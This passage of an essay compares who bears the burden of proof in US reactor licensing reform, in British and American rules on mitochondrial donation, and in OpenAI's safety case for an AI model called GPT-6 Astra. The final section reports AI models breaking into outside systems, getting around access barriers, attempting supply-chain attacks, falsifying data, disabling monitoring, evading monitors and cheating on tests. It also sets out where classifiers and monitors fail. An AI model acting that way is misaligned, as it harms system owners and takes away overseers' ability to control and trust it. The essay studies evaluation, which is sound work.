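| Faster hearings | Final, for cases opening from 3 December |
| Smaller role for the independent safety committee | Due on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections |
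| General rewrite of reactor licensing | Proposed in July |
| End of the duty to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" | Proposed in July |

Part 53 lets designers choose how to show that a new kind of reactor is safe, instead of following detailed requirements written for conventional ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). Designers still have to supply the evidence. The general rewrite is much broader than Part 53, and the proposal is 553 pages long, according to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

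The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's independent safety committee would no longer have to review licence renewals and would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Applicants would still bear the burden of proof, but fewer experts would check whether they had met it.

### Whether deadlines move the burden

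A deadline moves the burden of proof only if the reactor becomes legal when the deadline passes. Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act, a company could generally start making a new chemical if EPA had not acted by the end of the review period. The executive order on reactors contains no such clause. If the NRC misses a deadline, a cap limits the fees it can charge, but the applicant still has no licence. The deadline can also be paused when the applicant is at fault.

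The NRC planned to finish reviewing Orano's application for a uranium enrichment plant by April 2027, but the company answered only about half of the agency's questions before asking for more time. The NRC moved its estimate to June, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026). Orano still had to supply the missing information.

Deadlines could nevertheless lower the standard of proof in practice. NuScale's safety review took more than twice the 18 months that the order allows. If the NRC received a similar application today, it could reject it, pause the deadline until the company finished its tests, or accept weaker evidence, which would mean less protection for the public. If companies instead finish their tests before applying, the deadline mainly moves work earlier.

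Staff shortages make weaker scrutiny more likely. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that interns and fellows would replace them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* also reports that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs.

The hearing rule could make it harder to oppose a plant. In March, the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) proposed requiring opponents to argue the merits of an objection before the judges decided whether to hear it. The Breakthrough Institute favours nuclear power, but its *NRC Should Streamline Adjudications, not Shift the Burden* objected to this requirement while supporting faster hearings. The NRC dropped the requirement from the final rule, according to National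 Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

The final rule still sets a date after which any new objection must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed case. Hearings will also start before the staff finish their technical review. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reported the NRC's general counsel as saying that the hearings would end no later than the review. If a company changes its design late, as NuScale did, opponents may learn of a problem only after the date has passed and the stricter test applies.

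The executive order came closer to shifting the burden for reactors that the Department of Energy or the military had already tested. It directed the NRC not to revisit risks that those departments had addressed, so their findings would have replaced some of the proof an applicant must normally provide. The NRC's final rule does not go that far. Applicants can reuse the departments' data, but according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, they must still show compliance with every requirement and identify how the commercial plant differs from the demonstration reactor.

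The radiation proposal would shift the burden of proof more clearly. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that operators must now keep doses below a legal limit and also keep trying to reduce them as far as is reasonable. An operator may therefore have to justify a dose that is already under the limit. Without the duty to keep reducing doses, the operator could just comply with the limit, and anyone who wanted lower doses would have to persuade the NRC to change it. The duty is based on a model in which any dose adds some risk of cancer. The order says that the model lacks a sound scientific basis, but researchers find it very hard to tell cancers caused by low doses of radiation from other cancers, so whichever side has to prove its case will have trouble doing so.

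## Mitochondrial donation in Britain and the United States

Mitochondrial donation is a fertility technique for women who might otherwise pass on a serious inherited disease. Doctors can test it on embryos and animals, but they can learn whether it is safe for people only by following the children born through it. Britain allows it for selected patients while doctors gather this evidence. In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering it.

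### How the technique works

Mitochondria supply a cell with most of its energy. They have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause blindness, heart failure and early death. About 1 in 5,000 babies has such a disorder, according to *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025).

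Some women carry the fault in only some copies of their mitochondrial DNA. The share of faulty copies varies between their eggs, so a clinic can often test their embryos and choose one with few of them. Women who carry the fault in all or nearly all copies seldom have such an embryo.

For these women the Newcastle Fertility Centre in northern England uses a method called pronuclear transfer:

1. Doctors fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, usually with the same man's sperm.
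2. Eight to thirteen hours later, an embryologist removes the pronuclei, which contain the nuclear DNA from egg and sperm, from both fertilised eggs.
3. The embryologist puts the parents' pronuclei into the donor's egg.
4. The embryo grows for five or six days before doctors place it in the mother's womb or freeze it.

The child inherits nuclear DNA from the parents and almost all of its mitochondrial DNA from the donor. Maternal spindle transfer, a similar method, moves the mother's nuclear DNA before fertilisation. Both methods can carry over a few of the mother's mitochondria. If these multiply faster than the donor's, the faulty DNA may become common again, which researchers call reversion.

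### "Not unsafe"

British law forbade clinics to alter the DNA of an egg or embryo intended for treatment. In 2008 Parliament gave itself the power to make an exception, by regulations, for serious mitochondrial disease. The government then asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics, to examine the evidence. The HFEA set up a panel of scientists and doctors, which reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014.

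At each stage, the panel concluded that the evidence "does not suggest that these techniques are unsafe", as quoted in BioEdge's *HFEA finds mitochondrial transfer 'not unsafe'*. Some readers took this to mean more than it did. Medical Xpress (2014) reported in June that the HFEA had found the techniques safe, but its next sentence quoted the panel as calling them "not unsafe" for a "specific and defined group of patients".

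"Not shown unsafe" means that people looked for evidence of harm and did not find enough of it. The value of that result depends on how likely they were to find the harm if it existed. Suppose a treatment gives 1 patient in 100 a liver disease, and researchers try it on 20 people. There is an 82 per cent chance that none of them will fall ill. The treatment is then not shown unsafe, but the trial provides little evidence that it is safe. Showing that it is safe would require a test that a dangerous treatment would probably fail.

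British law put the burden of proof on supporters, so "not shown unsafe" was not enough for approval. In 2014 the panel did not claim that supporters had met this burden, and it said that researchers still had to complete some experiments before clinics offered treatment. Marcy Darnovsky, who directed the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of heritable genetic changes, called the panel's conclusions "tepid" in the group's *UK Agency's Update on "Three-Person IVF" Leaves Safety Questions Unresolved*.

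### From Parliament's vote to the first patients

Parliament approved the regulations in February 2015, before the experiments were complete. A month earlier, the health minister Jane Ellison had told a member only that the experiments were making good progress (Parallel Parliament, *In Vitro Fertilisation*, 2015). The stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler later called the approval "more political than scientific" (quoted in BioEdge).

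Critics who say this overlook that the vote only ended the absolute ban. No clinic could apply for a licence until the HFEA was satisfied that the techniques were safe and effective enough. Parliament had accepted mitochondrial donation in principle and left the safety decision to the regulator.

The panel's fourth report, the HFEA's *Scientific review* (2016), considered the new experiments. Embryos made by pronuclear transfer contained less than 2 per cent of the mother's mitochondrial DNA and showed no detectable increase in chromosome abnormalities. But three research groups had also grown stem cells from embryos made by either method, and the mother's mitochondrial DNA had increased again in 5 of the 31 cell lines, sometimes to nearly 100 per cent. Stem cells in a dish are a poor model of a fetus, and the panel could not tell whether the same increase would happen in a child. The evidence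 from people included one failed pregnancy and a conference abstract about one baby.

The panel nevertheless recommended cautious use. "Research cannot answer every question before a new treatment is offered," it wrote, nor should anyone expect it to guarantee that the first use will be safe. The panel judged the risk acceptable only for women who were likely to pass on a fatal or serious disease and had no acceptable alternative. Clinics would have to show that named staff had the skills needed, offer tests during pregnancy and encourage families to take part in long-term follow-up. If the results were good, clinics could later treat other patients.

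The HFEA's panel had also decided in 2014 that researchers did not first need to produce healthy monkeys by pronuclear transfer. Kathleen Sebelius faced a similar gap in the evidence with Plan B One-Step, and she kept the restriction for everyone under 17 because data on 11-year-olds were lacking. The panel instead allowed a small amount of use under conditions that would help to fill the gap.

The care programme began in 2017. The clinic needs a licence, and an HFEA committee must also approve each patient. McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* that the committee had approved all 32 applications it had decided by the time the results came out. The clinic seems to have put forward suitable patients, so this record need not mean that the committee was lax. Hyslop and colleagues examined what was left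 of the fertilised eggs of ten women who had faults in most, but not all, of their mitochondrial DNA. Only 4.5 per cent of the eggs had less than 30 per cent faulty DNA, the level the clinic prefers for embryo testing.

### The results of July 2025

| | Pronuclear transfer | Embryo testing |
|---|---|---|
| Women whose eggs the clinic tried to fertilise | 22 | 39 |
| Women with a pregnancy confirmed by ultrasound | 8 (36%) | 16 (41%) |
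| Children born | 8 | 18 |
| Highest level of faulty DNA in a child's blood | 16% | 7% (10 children tested) |

Seven women had given birth after pronuclear transfer, one of them to identical twins, and an eighth was still pregnant. A standard test found no faulty mitochondrial DNA in the blood of five of the newborns. The other three had levels of 5, 12 and 16 per cent. In the child with 5 per cent, doctors could no longer detect any at 18 months. All eight children were well below the level of about 60 per cent above which the risk of symptoms rises.

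Hyslop and colleagues could not explain the two highest readings. The embryologists had not carried over an unusually large amount of the mother's cell material in either case, and the level in the programme's unused embryos never exceeded 3.9 per cent. The mothers' mitochondria may therefore have multiplied after the transfer. British rules stopped the clinic from measuring the level in embryos it meant to use, and none of the women chose testing during pregnancy, so doctors first learned the levels after birth.

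All eight children were healthy at birth and were developing normally. One later had brief epileptic jerks, which stopped without treatment after three months. Another had high blood fats and an abnormal heart rhythm, both of which responded to treatment. McFarland and colleagues could not say whether the technique had caused either child's problems. Ordinary IVF carries a higher risk of heart defects, and the mother of the child with the heart problem had extremely high blood fats during pregnancy.

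Newcastle Hospitals announced that none of the children showed signs of mitochondrial disease. This is encouraging but weak evidence by itself. Five of the eight have mothers with variants that cause Leber hereditary optic neuropathy, a form of blindness that usually begins in early adulthood and never develops in many carriers. Most untreated children with the same variants would also seem healthy at this age. The measured levels of faulty DNA are better evidence, though doctors could sample only blood and urine and do not know how closely levels there match those in the heart or brain.

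Eight children are also too few to rule out a serious risk. If the technique harmed 1 child in 10, the chance of seeing no harm among eight would still be 43 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harm was below 1 in 100, doctors would need to see about 300 children in a row without harm, which would take about 300 years at Newcastle's pace.

No one had followed the children for long, either. McFarland and colleagues' manuscript gives the age of the oldest as five, but an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society gives their ages as six months to just over two years. The Niche's *Early encouraging mitochondrial donation study produced 8 babies but long road ahead* (2025) reported that the team planned to follow them to the age of five.

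### Evidence from outside the British programme

Some of the most worrying evidence comes from fertility clinics that used spindle transfer for women without mitochondrial disease. Dagan Wells, a reproductive geneticist at Oxford, told Callaway (2025) that his team had found carried-over mitochondria in two of seven children conceived this way in Greece. Hyslop and colleagues cite a case in which the mother's mitochondrial DNA made up 40 to 60 per cent of the child's total. This did not harm the child because the mother's mitochondria were normal, but the same level of faulty DNA could be dangerous. In *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies*, Costa-Borges and Wells (2026) write that recent data still raise questions about how reliably the methods prevent disease.

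Australia legalised mitochondrial donation in 2022 and is preparing a trial. Its researchers began practising spindle transfer in the laboratory in the first half of 2026, according to Monash University's *June 2026 update* (2026).

Other clinics are selling the technique to older women who have trouble conceiving. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (Liu, 2026) summarises a *Nature* investigation that found such clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas. One in Kyiv charges from $7,400. The evidence that the technique helps these women is very weak. In one study, 6 of 25 participants gave birth, and in another only 1 of 30 did. Neither study had a control group. The British panel accepted an uncertain risk only to prevent a grave disease, so its reasoning does not extend to this use. Many of the children born through these clinics may also grow up without long-term monitoring, so wider access will not necessarily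 produce better evidence.

### The American budget clause

In the United States, researchers must apply to the FDA before trying a new treatment such as mitochondrial donation in people. Since the end of 2015, a clause in the annual spending law has barred the agency from considering trials that involve deliberately making or altering a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. The clause covers mitochondrial donation because daughters pass on the donor's mitochondria. The version in a spending bill for 2027 bars the FDA from using its funds to receive such an application and adds that no such application may take effect, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*.

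American drug law ordinarily places the burden of proof on the applicant, who can meet it with evidence. This clause makes that impossible because the FDA may not receive the application containing the evidence. Even 300 healthy children born in Britain after mitochondrial donation would not change that. The court in *Tummino* could compare Sebelius's reason with the evidence and reject it, but here the agency makes no decision for a judge to review.

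Congress does have to renew the clause with each year's budget, but this regular chance to reconsider it has not led to much scrutiny. The Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?*, a defence of the clause, reports that a House subcommittee dropped it in 2019 and the full committee restored it about two weeks later, after a brief meeting and with support from both parties. Restoring it did not require anyone to show that mitochondrial donation was dangerous.

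Supporters can reply that elected politicians should decide whether to permit heritable changes, and that the FDA has no authority to settle moral questions. That is a good argument for a vote in Congress, but a weaker one for forbidding the FDA to look at safety data that could inform the vote. The clause also treats mitochondrial donation like editing the genes of embryos, although the evidence on the two is very different. Scientific American reported that Shoukhrat Mitalipov and Paula Amato, researchers in Oregon who had studied reversion, thought a clinical trial worthwhile because the diseases were often fatal and had no cure.

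### Objections that better safety data would not settle

Some objections to heritable changes are partly about safety. Four of the eight British children are girls, including two of the three with detectable faulty DNA. Because levels vary between eggs, a woman with 12 per cent faulty DNA could have a child with a higher level. Clinics should carry the burden of proof on that risk, since they have the medical records and can keep following the families. They could also remove the risk by transferring only male embryos, but this would leave some patients with no embryos to use.

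Other critics think it wrong to alter human inheritance even if every descendant is healthy. No clinical trial could answer that objection, so if the burden stayed on the clinics, they would have to disprove a moral view, which they could never do. Under the presumption of liberty, the critics would have to explain what is wrong with a harmless change and persuade a legislature that it justifies a ban.

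The child's interests are harder to assign to one side. A child cannot consent to the risk, and the parents receive much of the benefit. David Clancy, a biologist at Lancaster University, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to two papers on the use of mitochondrial donation* that women who mainly want to avoid the disease could use a donor's egg or adopt. The technique's benefit over those options is a genetic link between mother and child. Because this is a smaller benefit than avoiding the disease, it justifies less risk, and the proof of safety should be stricter.

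Defenders can answer that the child would probably not exist without the treatment, so the treatment makes the child worse off only if living with its effects is worse than never existing. Many people find that answer too permissive because it would excuse almost any reckless fertility treatment. Mill's presumption is strongest when people risk only their own health. Here the child bears the physical risk, so it is reasonable to make the clinic justify that risk.

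The last objection concerns public consent. In *Human gene editing is a social and political matter*, the Center for Genetics and Society argued that scientists should not make such decisions alone. In Britain, the government asked the HFEA in 2012 to consult the public on the social and ethical effects of mitochondrial donation, and Parliament voted in 2015. Supporters had to win a majority once, after which the law required them to provide evidence about safety but no further proof that the public approved.

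### The 2015 summit's two conditions

Supporters of gene editing face a more demanding test. In December 2015, weeks after the British regulations took effect, the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organising committee considered germline editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that descendants can inherit. According to the statement published as Issues in Science and Technology's *On Human Gene Editing*, clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" two conditions were met:

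- researchers have resolved the relevant safety and efficacy issues, on the basis of a proper balancing of risks, benefits and alternatives;
- there is "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use is appropriate.

Both of the summit's conditions put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, and both must be met, so even a perfectly safe edit would have to wait for consensus. A 2025 statement on superintelligent AI sets a similar pair of conditions.

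A strict reading of the safety condition could prevent any first use, because some of the evidence can come only from children born through the technique. The wording on balancing risks and alternatives allows a less strict reading, close to the HFEA panel's test of whether a treatment is safe enough for patients who lack a better option.

The consensus condition is harder to meet because a determined minority can block a consensus indefinitely, even when a majority could outvote it. The committee justified the condition by warning that genetic alterations would be difficult to remove and would not stay within one country, and that enhancements for some people could worsen inequality. These concerns are much weaker for mitochondrial donation, which changes only 37 genes, has so far involved few families, and offers no obvious enhancement.

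Relias Media's *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities* reports that the committee found that no proposed use met its criteria and recommended revisiting the matter regularly. But the committee's two conditions include no measure of consensus, so supporters cannot know what would meet them. Requiring a legislative vote, such as the one Parliament held in 2015, would still make supporters win public approval, and everyone could see whether they had.

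## GPT-6 Astra and what it takes to judge an AI model safe

GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose AI model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI judged the model safe enough under rules it had written. Those rules placed the burden of proof on the people who wanted to release Astra, much as drug law places it on the manufacturer, but OpenAI's own leaders decided whether the evidence was good enough.

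An AI model is also harder to judge than a pill or a reactor design. The same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on its safeguards, the tools it can use and who is using it, and nobody has a complete list of what it can do.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add protections or stop. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI may not release it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. If a model in development reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while building and testing it, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

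In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of the following:

- find previously unknown flaws in many important, well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks of every severity, without human help;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the break-in and early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen controls at every stage of training.

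| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Classed Astra as Critical, but said its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with advanced cybersecurity work limited to selected testers |

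In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, its announcement of 7 August 2026, OpenAI treated missing evidence as a reason to restrict its own product. It had not yet established that Astra was Critical, but it imposed the stricter controls because it could not rule that out.

The standard of proof for release is less clear. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" gives no figure for how much risk may remain. Only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the release, while the NRC took more than three years to review the safety of NuScale's reactor. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI had been strengthening its cybersecurity safeguards since at least February, but the company had very little time to study Astra itself.

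### Arguing that the model lacks a dangerous ability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has worked on safety cases for AI since 2024. A developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards will contain the ability, or that the model can be trusted not to use it harmfully. OpenAI used all three arguments for Astra.

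For the most serious biological risks, OpenAI relied on Astra's lack of ability. Its Critical threshold in biology covers, among other things, helping an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, reports four indirect tests. The scores below are the highest achieved by either Astra or a version trained not to refuse requests.

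| Task | Best score | Score that would suggest Critical ability |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how well altered virus shells assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predict how mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predict which animal cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predict the evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra scored below the danger threshold on every test, but the thresholds are rough. OpenAI says they are difficult to set, and it based most of them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests also measure related abilities rather than the dangerous ability itself. A critic could accept every score and still think the model might help a weapons programme.

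A test score is also only a lower limit on what a model can do. AISI has found that letting AI agents use more computing power during a test changes their measured ability. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it seem to know less than it does. Astra scored 63 per cent on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the experts' 80 per cent, but 90 per cent when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers.

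OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked offensive cyber capabilities. AISI had published a template for this kind of argument in November 2024. By February 2026 OpenAI was treating one of its models as High in cybersecurity, and seven months later it classed Astra as Critical.

To test Astra, OpenAI's experts told it to break into a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

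Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, although someone could reasonably have argued from these results that it fell just short.

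The argument from inability doesn't require trusting the users or the model. But it gets weaker as models improve, and developers cannot easily restore it, although they can try to keep dangerous material out of the training data. On 26 October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for some biological models that anyone can download, but further training might undo it.

### Arguing that safeguards will contain it

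OpenAI's safety case for Astra in cybersecurity therefore depended heavily on safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers, smaller programs that scan conversations for dangerous content. Another system reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that seems unauthorised. OpenAI can also restrict or close accounts, and reserves some functions for users it has vetted.

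OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran this test on the model without the other safeguards. Suppose a classifier misses 5 per cent of such requests. If the two safeguards fail independently, about 0.4 per cent of requests will get past both (8.5 per cent of 5 per cent). But if any wording that gets past the classifier also gets past the model, 5 per cent will get past both, about twelve times as many. For biology, OpenAI says it trains the refusals separately from the classifiers so that they are less likely to fail together.

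Four private companies looked for serious jailbreaks in Astra with its safeguards on and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks, which the company then tried to fix. These searches had an advantage over ordinary attackers because they could use the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safety policies. People disagree about how serious a jailbreak must be before a model should be restricted, as the American order against Claude Fable 5 later showed.

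OpenAI says that jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request probably exist for any model of this type, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. That is a reasonable aim against criminals with little time or money, but it is less reassuring against a government or an attacker who can reuse a published jailbreak.

The monitoring system also has gaps. It works alongside the model instead of approving each action in advance, so Astra can do harm before the system stops it. Some requests arrive in a form that the system can check but cannot pause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and can sometimes evade monitors when told to.

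### Arguing that the model can be trusted

A model can also cause harm without a malicious user, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Developers therefore test its alignment, which roughly means whether it does what people intend and stays within the limits they set.

After the break-in, OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking problems and planted a decoy in the surrounding computer system. A model could get the answer by attacking the decoy, but doing so was outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, each model met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent.

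AISI found more worrying behaviour when it gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which the internet seemed to be open by accident, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In some runs Astra attempted a supply-chain attack, trying to slip malicious code into software outside the challenge. This kind of behaviour occurred in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it more explicitly.

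OpenAI had included these figures in the system card. AISI published its own account on 28 September and reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that Astra was better aligned on the company's own tests, because those tests covered different behaviour. Part of the increase may be due to Astra's greater ability, since a weaker model may not get far enough to carry out such an attack.

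OpenAI had accepted the case for GPT-6 Astra, but it did not treat that decision as approval of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), said that the company had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

As models become more capable, safeguards and alignment have to work better. Suppose a model can do at most $1,000 of damage when it fails, and it fails once in 10,000 uses. The average damage is then at most 10 cents per use. If a more capable model can do $10 million of damage, it must fail no more than once in 100 million uses to stay within the same limit. A model that fails half as often as its predecessor is better aligned, but it may still be more dangerous because each failure can do more damage.

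### Approving a configuration

A finding that an AI model is safe applies to a particular configuration of the model, its safeguards, its tools and its users. Even a change in who may use it can make a large difference. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives vetted cybersecurity workers fewer restrictions. OpenAI tested how often Astra completed the same kinds of task with and without this access.

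| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Write code that demonstrates a security flaw | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulate an attack to test an organisation's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra is the underlying model in both columns. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of the requests in a broader set of advanced cyber tasks, so vetted users do not get everything the model can do.

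OpenAI's limits on advanced cybersecurity work differ from the prescription rule for Plan B. The FDA's scientists had found Plan B safe without a prescription, but OpenAI did not find Astra safe without the limits. They were part of what it approved, so the presumption of access would cover Astra with those limits in place. Someone who wants to remove them is asking for a different configuration and should first have to show that it is safe.

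The argument changes if OpenAI finds Daybreak Blue safe for all vetted defenders. A hospital's security team that passes the same checks as a bank's could then fairly ask why it may not join. Under the presumption of access, whoever excludes the hospital would have to justify the decision to it. OpenAI says it expects the early safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, and that it plans to expand access for defensive work.

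Configurations also change quickly. On 29 September, less than four weeks after the release, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A tester who had studied Astra's answers to single questions would have learned little about an agent that works all day. NuScale needed a second approval when it redesigned its reactor module to produce more power. A comparable rule for AI would require new evidence when a developer gives a model new tools, removes a safeguard or opens it to a different group of users.

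Small improvements should not require a complete new review, or developers might put off repairing safeguards. The safety case could instead list the changes that would undermine it. If it assumes that a person approves every payment, for example, letting the agent pay by itself would require a new case, but redesigning its menu would not. This is much harder for models with public weights because users can change the configuration themselves.

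### What a clean test record can show

Suppose testers run a model 10,000 times and it never does anything seriously harmful. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time, set this equal to 0.05. For small values of p the answer is close to

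p = 3/n

If a model completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times, up to 30,000 failures would be consistent with the tests. To lower the limit to one failure in 100 million uses, testers would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

Two of the clean results in the system card are large enough to make this calculation useful. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra never falsified data in the 20,000 runs whose instructions explained that inaccurate data could harm the models' welfare. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and let Astra continue them. OpenAI's monitor found no case in the most severe category, which covers actions that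 are part of a broader harmful plan.

| Clean record | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 trials (example) | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 20,000 trials (Apollo) | 0.015% | 15,000 |
| 54,218 trials (OpenAI) | 0.0055% | about 5,500 |

These are upper limits, and the true rates could be zero. But the clean records cover only particular behaviours under particular instructions. When Apollo left out the explanation of the harm, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. In OpenAI's coding tasks, 34 of Astra's responses received a flag in the second most severe category, which includes disabling monitoring systems and deleting stored data without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags on the same tasks. At Astra's rate, 100 million similar tasks would produce about 63,000 flags.

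#### When the calculation is too optimistic

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write 100 scenarios and run each one 100 times, they have 10,000 trials. But if the model nearly always behaves the same way within a scenario, they have learned little more than they would from 100 trials, for which the upper limit is 3 per cent.

The upper limit of 3/n also holds only if the testers notice every failure. OpenAI used an AI monitor to look for misconduct in the coding tasks. If such a monitor detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

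The trials should also resemble real use. OpenAI warns that the tasks its engineers set may differ from those its customers set. Attackers make this problem much worse because they do not choose requests at random. If one wording in a million makes a model help with a serious attack, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others. Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's chances. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

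Some models can tell that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass and then misbehave in use. Apollo found that the possibility of being tested came up in Astra's reasoning in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

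A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's hacking challenges might be simulations, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, those attacks are weaker evidence that it would be dangerous in the real world. But AISI pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

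OpenAI tried to allow for this in its coding tests by excluding tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the claim that Astra behaves better, but OpenAI could not exclude cases where a model suspected a test without mentioning it.

#### Tests that models cheat on or outgrow

A model may also cheat on tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, by doing something forbidden or outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of tests. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, but breaking into the marking system is itself a worrying skill.

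Other tests have become too easy. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. The score may be inflated because Astra could have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

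METR, a non-profit, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If two models pass that limit, METR's tests cannot reliably show which is more capable or by how much. A developer could not use these tests to show that a model is unable to do a month's work on its own.

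The tests of Astra were still useful, because they found dangerous abilities and unauthorised behaviour before release. But such tests are much better at detecting a danger than at ruling one out, so it matters a great deal here who bears the burden of proof.

### What "feasible" means for an AI model

People who call an AI model feasible may mean that developers can build it, that they can operate it safely at scale, or that a restriction on it would work. The case of Astra shows why distinguishing these meanings is useful.

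OpenAI had built a working model by August 2026, so the technology was feasible. Feasibility is a weak reason for allowing access, since a weapon that any small group could make would also be feasible.

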